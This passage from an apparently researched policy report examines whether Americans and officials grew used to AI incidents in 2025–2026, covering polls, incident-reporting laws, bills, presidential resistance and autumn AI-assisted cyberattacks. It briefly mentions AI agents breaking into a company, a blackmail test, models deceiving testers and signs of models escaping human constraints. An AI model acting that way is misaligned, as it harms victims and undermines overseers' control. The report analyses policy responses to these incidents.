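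Rutgers found a similar split on a different question. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The overall figure barely changed from 46%. The change of president in January 2025 may have affected how each party's supporters saw AI, which the new administration was keen to promote. Supporters of a party that is out of power have other reasons to worry, and the same incidents might have produced a different trend under a different government.

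Conservatives were as concerned about human extinction in 2026 as they had been in 2023. Whatever effect politics had, concern did not fall in either group.

### Had people heard of the incidents?

In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and greater oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. People often overstate how closely they follow the news, and the 69% refers to the companies' calls, not the break-in that helped prompt them. Even so, ignorance of the news is unlikely to explain the small changes in September.

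For the earlier incidents, the closest figures are about AI news in general. In Annenberg's surveys, 78% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI in February and March 2026, and 76% had in June and July. The share who had heard "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%. News of the Mexican data theft and of Mythos came out during or between these surveys, yet people did not report hearing more about AI, which fits the weak public reaction to those cases.

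The people who had heard least about AI also had the most negative view of it. In the summer survey, 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of heavy users. Of the non-users, 54% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Much of the public's unease must therefore come from something other than detailed knowledge of AI incidents, such as distrust of the companies, general dislike of the technology or what friends and relatives say about it.

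### Following the same people

Most of these series compare totals from one survey to the next. A total can hold steady because people didn't change their minds or because equal numbers became calmer and more worried. Pew's age groups show that the second can happen. Habituation is a change within a person, so national totals can provide only indirect evidence of it.

Annenberg is the exception, because it interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both surveys. Their answers became less negative by 1.4 percentage points on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.1-point fall in negativity to a 2.3-point rise, so there was no detectable change. The correlation between a person's two answers on AI's impact was 0.64, so many people must have answered somewhat differently the second time, although some of that is the ordinary inconsistency of survey responses.

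Even these interviews measure how worried people were four months apart, not how strongly they reacted to any one incident. To detect habituation, pollsters would need to question the same people soon after each of several similar incidents and ask which ones they had heard of.

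## Did governments keep responding, and did the alarm of September 2026 last?

Americans as a whole did not become less worried about AI. Their officials did not respond to new AI incidents later or with weaker measures between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, as they would have if they had grown used to them. Letters, bills and investigations about advanced AI became more common, and many came soon after an incident, though the rules that bound AI companies had other origins.

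### Which measures followed an incident?

The table lists the main American actions on advanced AI models since GTG-1002 and how long each came after Anthropic or OpenAI announced the preceding event.

| Kind of action | What officials did | Event before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, 26 November 2025 | GTG-1002 | 13 days |
| Hearing | Two House subcommittees questioned Anthropic and others, 17 December 2025 | GTG-1002 | 34 days |
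| Meeting | The Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair met bank chiefs, 7 April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Same day |
| Executive order | President Trump called for early government access to new models, 1 June | Mythos Preview | 55 days |
| Binding order | The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, 12 June | Mythos Preview | 66 days |
| Bills | Members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Hugging Face break-in | 2 days |
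| Letters | Two House members and 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, 31 July–3 August | Hugging Face break-in | 10–13 days |
| Subpoena | Alabama demanded records from OpenAI, 24 August | Hugging Face break-in | 34 days |
| Bill | Two progressives announced a ban on superintelligence, 3 September | Hugging Face break-in | 44 days |

The link between Mythos Preview and the June measures is likely but unproven. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", to 1 June. The order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not require licensing. Eleven days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government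 also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, a version of which later took part in the break-in. Lawfare (October 2026), in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Losing its best products for 19 days was a harsher penalty than any the federal government is publicly known to have imposed on OpenAI after the break-in. If Mythos was the trigger, federal officials took their toughest step because of what a model might do, before anyone was known to have used it to attack a victim.

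Some official action may also not be public. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not release information about the new testing arrangements ("Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework"). If federal testers have delayed or changed other models, a count based on public records would miss those actions.

### Rules for reporting incidents

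Legislators in California, New York and the European Union had written incident-reporting rules before the AI-run attacks of 2025 and 2026. The EU's AI Act passed in 2024, but the European Commission's first draft, in 2021, already required companies to report serious incidents. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. For makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, it sets a general limit of 15 days.

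California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour limit, about five weeks after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002. The disclosure did not prompt the bill, which the state legislature had passed in June.

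California's SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The law requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

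The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover more cases. It defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. The bill would also create a public register of the largest developers and have a congressional watchdog check every year that the developers' auditors remain independent. The post objects that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events.

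A shorter deadline would have made little difference at OpenAI, which was slow to notice the break-in but quick to report it. But if Google had been required to report within 72 hours whether or not harm occurred, officials might have learned of its models' break-ins two months sooner.

In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. His office argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear and formal way to learn when something went wrong with an advanced model. Developers would have seven days to report an incident and could be fined up to $2 million per violation, with each day of delay counting as a new violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill would protect the reports from public disclosure. California also keeps its reports confidential, with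 anonymised summaries due from 2027. Confidential reports can keep officials informed after journalists lose interest, but they can't build concern among voters, who never see them.

### What came of the bills?

The FRONTIER Act reached the House two days after OpenAI's admission but was not a reaction to it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft in early June. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion six days before, so the sponsors could have shortened the reporting deadline because of it, but they might equally have copied New York's deadline.

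For three years, the bill would also loosen some controls by overriding state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though not laws on their use. A document from Trahan's office singled out California's and New York's frontier safety laws in connection with the override, according to a news report on ArcaMax. Congress could therefore respond to AI incidents by suspending parts of the state laws that already deal with them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in committee.

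Other proposals kept coming. By 14 September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes several with sponsors from both parties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu, would require an off switch for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Senate Republican leader John Thune was still working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. None of these had enough support to pass.

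The sponsors of the most drastic bill also relied most openly on the summer's incidents. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at all kinds of mental work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders complained of a "frightening new story" nearly every day about companies losing control of their technology. The announcement cited the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another.

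Sanders cited the frequency of the incidents as a reason to act, which is the opposite of habituation. But he had already called for a pause on advanced AI, so the incidents gave him new arguments for one.

Sanders and Casar published the bill on 23 September. It would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to release a model. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also prohibit "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). One of these is the ability to deceive humans, which some models have already shown in tests, so regulators could find that the ban covered existing systems. Even a sympathetic campaign group, the Alliance for Secure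 AI, preferred something more measured.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. A week earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had described the window for any action before November's midterm elections as "essentially shut". By early December, no bill on superintelligence or the safety of advanced models had become law. Bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

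### Refusing to slow down

President Trump's opposition was one reason the bills stalled. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The next day Trump accepted a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He did not want to lose the American lead over China, because "whoever wins AI wins".

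The next day, he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Trump's resistance does not look like habituation. People who become used to a danger stop paying attention to it, whereas he addressed the subject repeatedly over ten days and gave reasons for his position. He objected to slowing the industry down and to having Congress write the rules, but not to every form of control, since his administration had pulled two of Anthropic's models from the market three months earlier. Habituation would also have made his resistance grow as the incidents multiplied, but he had already revoked his predecessor's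 main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, before the blackmail test, GTG-1002 or the break-in.

Another incident may alarm an official who has stopped noticing them, but it does little to persuade one who believes that the greater danger is China winning the race. It could even strengthen that belief, since a model that can break into companies unaided looks more valuable to a rival power. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, suggested that major AI safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred, but even those might not be enough to persuade officials who put the race first.

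House Speaker Mike Johnson took much the same view. He thought fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and said that companies were free to slow themselves down, but that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Other Republicans disagreed with Trump's language but did not embrace quick legislation. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draft its own rules first. Hawley was glad the administration was already testing models informally and wanted a law to make sure it continued.

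Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, according to several who were there, although the heads of the leading AI companies had asked to slow down three days earlier. John Barrasso, the party's second-ranking senator, pointed to a tight timetable and other priorities. Indifference is a better description of this than habituation, because a crowded agenda would have had the same effect on senators who had never become used to the problem.

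Voters were not asking for this restraint. In an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September, 64% of Americans, including about half of Republicans, said that AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About four in ten trusted neither party on AI.

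### The attacks of October to December

A series of AI-assisted attacks and near misses followed in the autumn. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web ("PHP rushes out emergency patches...", October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed.

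The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites (TechTarget, "PHP2Shell postmortem", December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no known mass attack ("PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive", October 2026). By the OECD's definition the flaws were therefore mostly a hazard, and large organisations accepted real disruption to guard against it. They would hardly have done so if they were bored of AI and hacking. The danger now is that site owners will remember the episode as a false alarm, even if the precautions prevented the harm.

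Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to "Double Trouble" (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Companies in Japan must report such breaches by law, so the rise does not depend on journalists' interest in the subject. It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused, because in many of the cases investigators only suspect its involvement.

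On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (November 2026), attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

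This was the calmest official response of the autumn, and it resembles Expel's verdict on JadePuffer in July. It could be a sign of habituation, since the agency described a sharp increase as more of the same. But the agency had looked into the attacks, published a warning and explained why it saw no need for new methods of defence. Recommending ordinary precautions is sensible if they stop nearly all the attacks, but many organisations do not take those precautions, and faster attacks give them less time to catch up.

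The FBI then warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks..."). Security agencies issue warnings and advice as part of their job and can't pass AI laws, so their notices would look much the same whether their staff were alarmed or had lost interest.

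American intelligence officials went further over cryptography. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg (December 2026, "NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports"). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They announced no pause, but said on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings (Anthropic and OpenAI, December 2026, "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography"). As with Mythos in the spring, officials sought a new restriction because of what models could do, before any reported attack.

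### After the midterm elections

Legislators were freer to cite the attacks as grounds for new measures, and some did. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on the 23rd Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's new majority, published an AI plan. According to Giella (2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority*), he cited recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking, and proposed mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create and a joint committee of both chambers. The next day, in response to much the same events, the British agency told organisations to keep up their ordinary defences.

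Van Hollen was replying to a letter from another Democratic senator, John Hickenlooper, who had asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Hickenlooper suggested a select committee and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people in control. He mentioned job losses, energy bills, water, blackouts and terrorism, and warned of a catastrophic incident in the near future. Unlike the officials who wrote to OpenAI in August, he did not refer to any particular AI incident. Four months after the break-in, concern about advanced AI apparently no longer depended on a recent incident.

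The letters came out of a leadership contest, when promises are easy to make. But the candidates would have had no reason to compete over AI if their colleagues had lost interest. State attorneys general were also still acting on the break-in. Eight of them cited it in October when they sued OpenAI over its safety claims.

Voters' interest is harder to measure. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The exit poll combined the two subjects, so some voters may have been thinking mainly of electricity bills, and a single poll cannot show a trend. Hickok and Rotenberg also object to Schumer moving much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors three years earlier. In September 2026 he asked for another private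 session, a classified briefing for all senators on model testing and AI-enabled cyberattacks (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China*, 2026).

Trump can still veto the new Democratic majority's bills. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected Democrats to prioritise AI regulation and the administration to oppose it strongly. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped the threat of a veto would push Democrats towards lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in a full Senate, and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 seats at most. On 5 December the Associated Press was still reporting on the party's plans in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst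 harms* (2026).

### China's statements

Chinese officials also spoke more about the dangers of AI that autumn. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign actors were using generative AI and deepfakes for espionage and disinformation, according to a machine-written OECD summary. His warning was about hostile people, much like Washington's reading of GTG-1002. On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'" (November 2026).

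The same month, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" (November 2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went much further. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to "Trump on superintelligence" (LessWrong, November 2026). Chen and the Qiushi essay addressed different subjects, so comparing them does not prove that Chinese policy changed between September and November. It is also unclear whether the summer's American incidents prompted the essay.

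China had motives beyond safety for such statements, since limits on the most advanced models would also hold back the American companies that lead the field. It had promised legislation but not yet passed it. Still, Trump and Johnson justified their refusal by assuming that China would press ahead if the United States slowed down. Several Democrats, including Representative Ro Khanna, had wanted Trump to test that assumption by seeking an agreement on inspections and safety standards when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. The November statements made such an agreement look a little more plausible, but they did not show that China would accept inspections of its laboratories.
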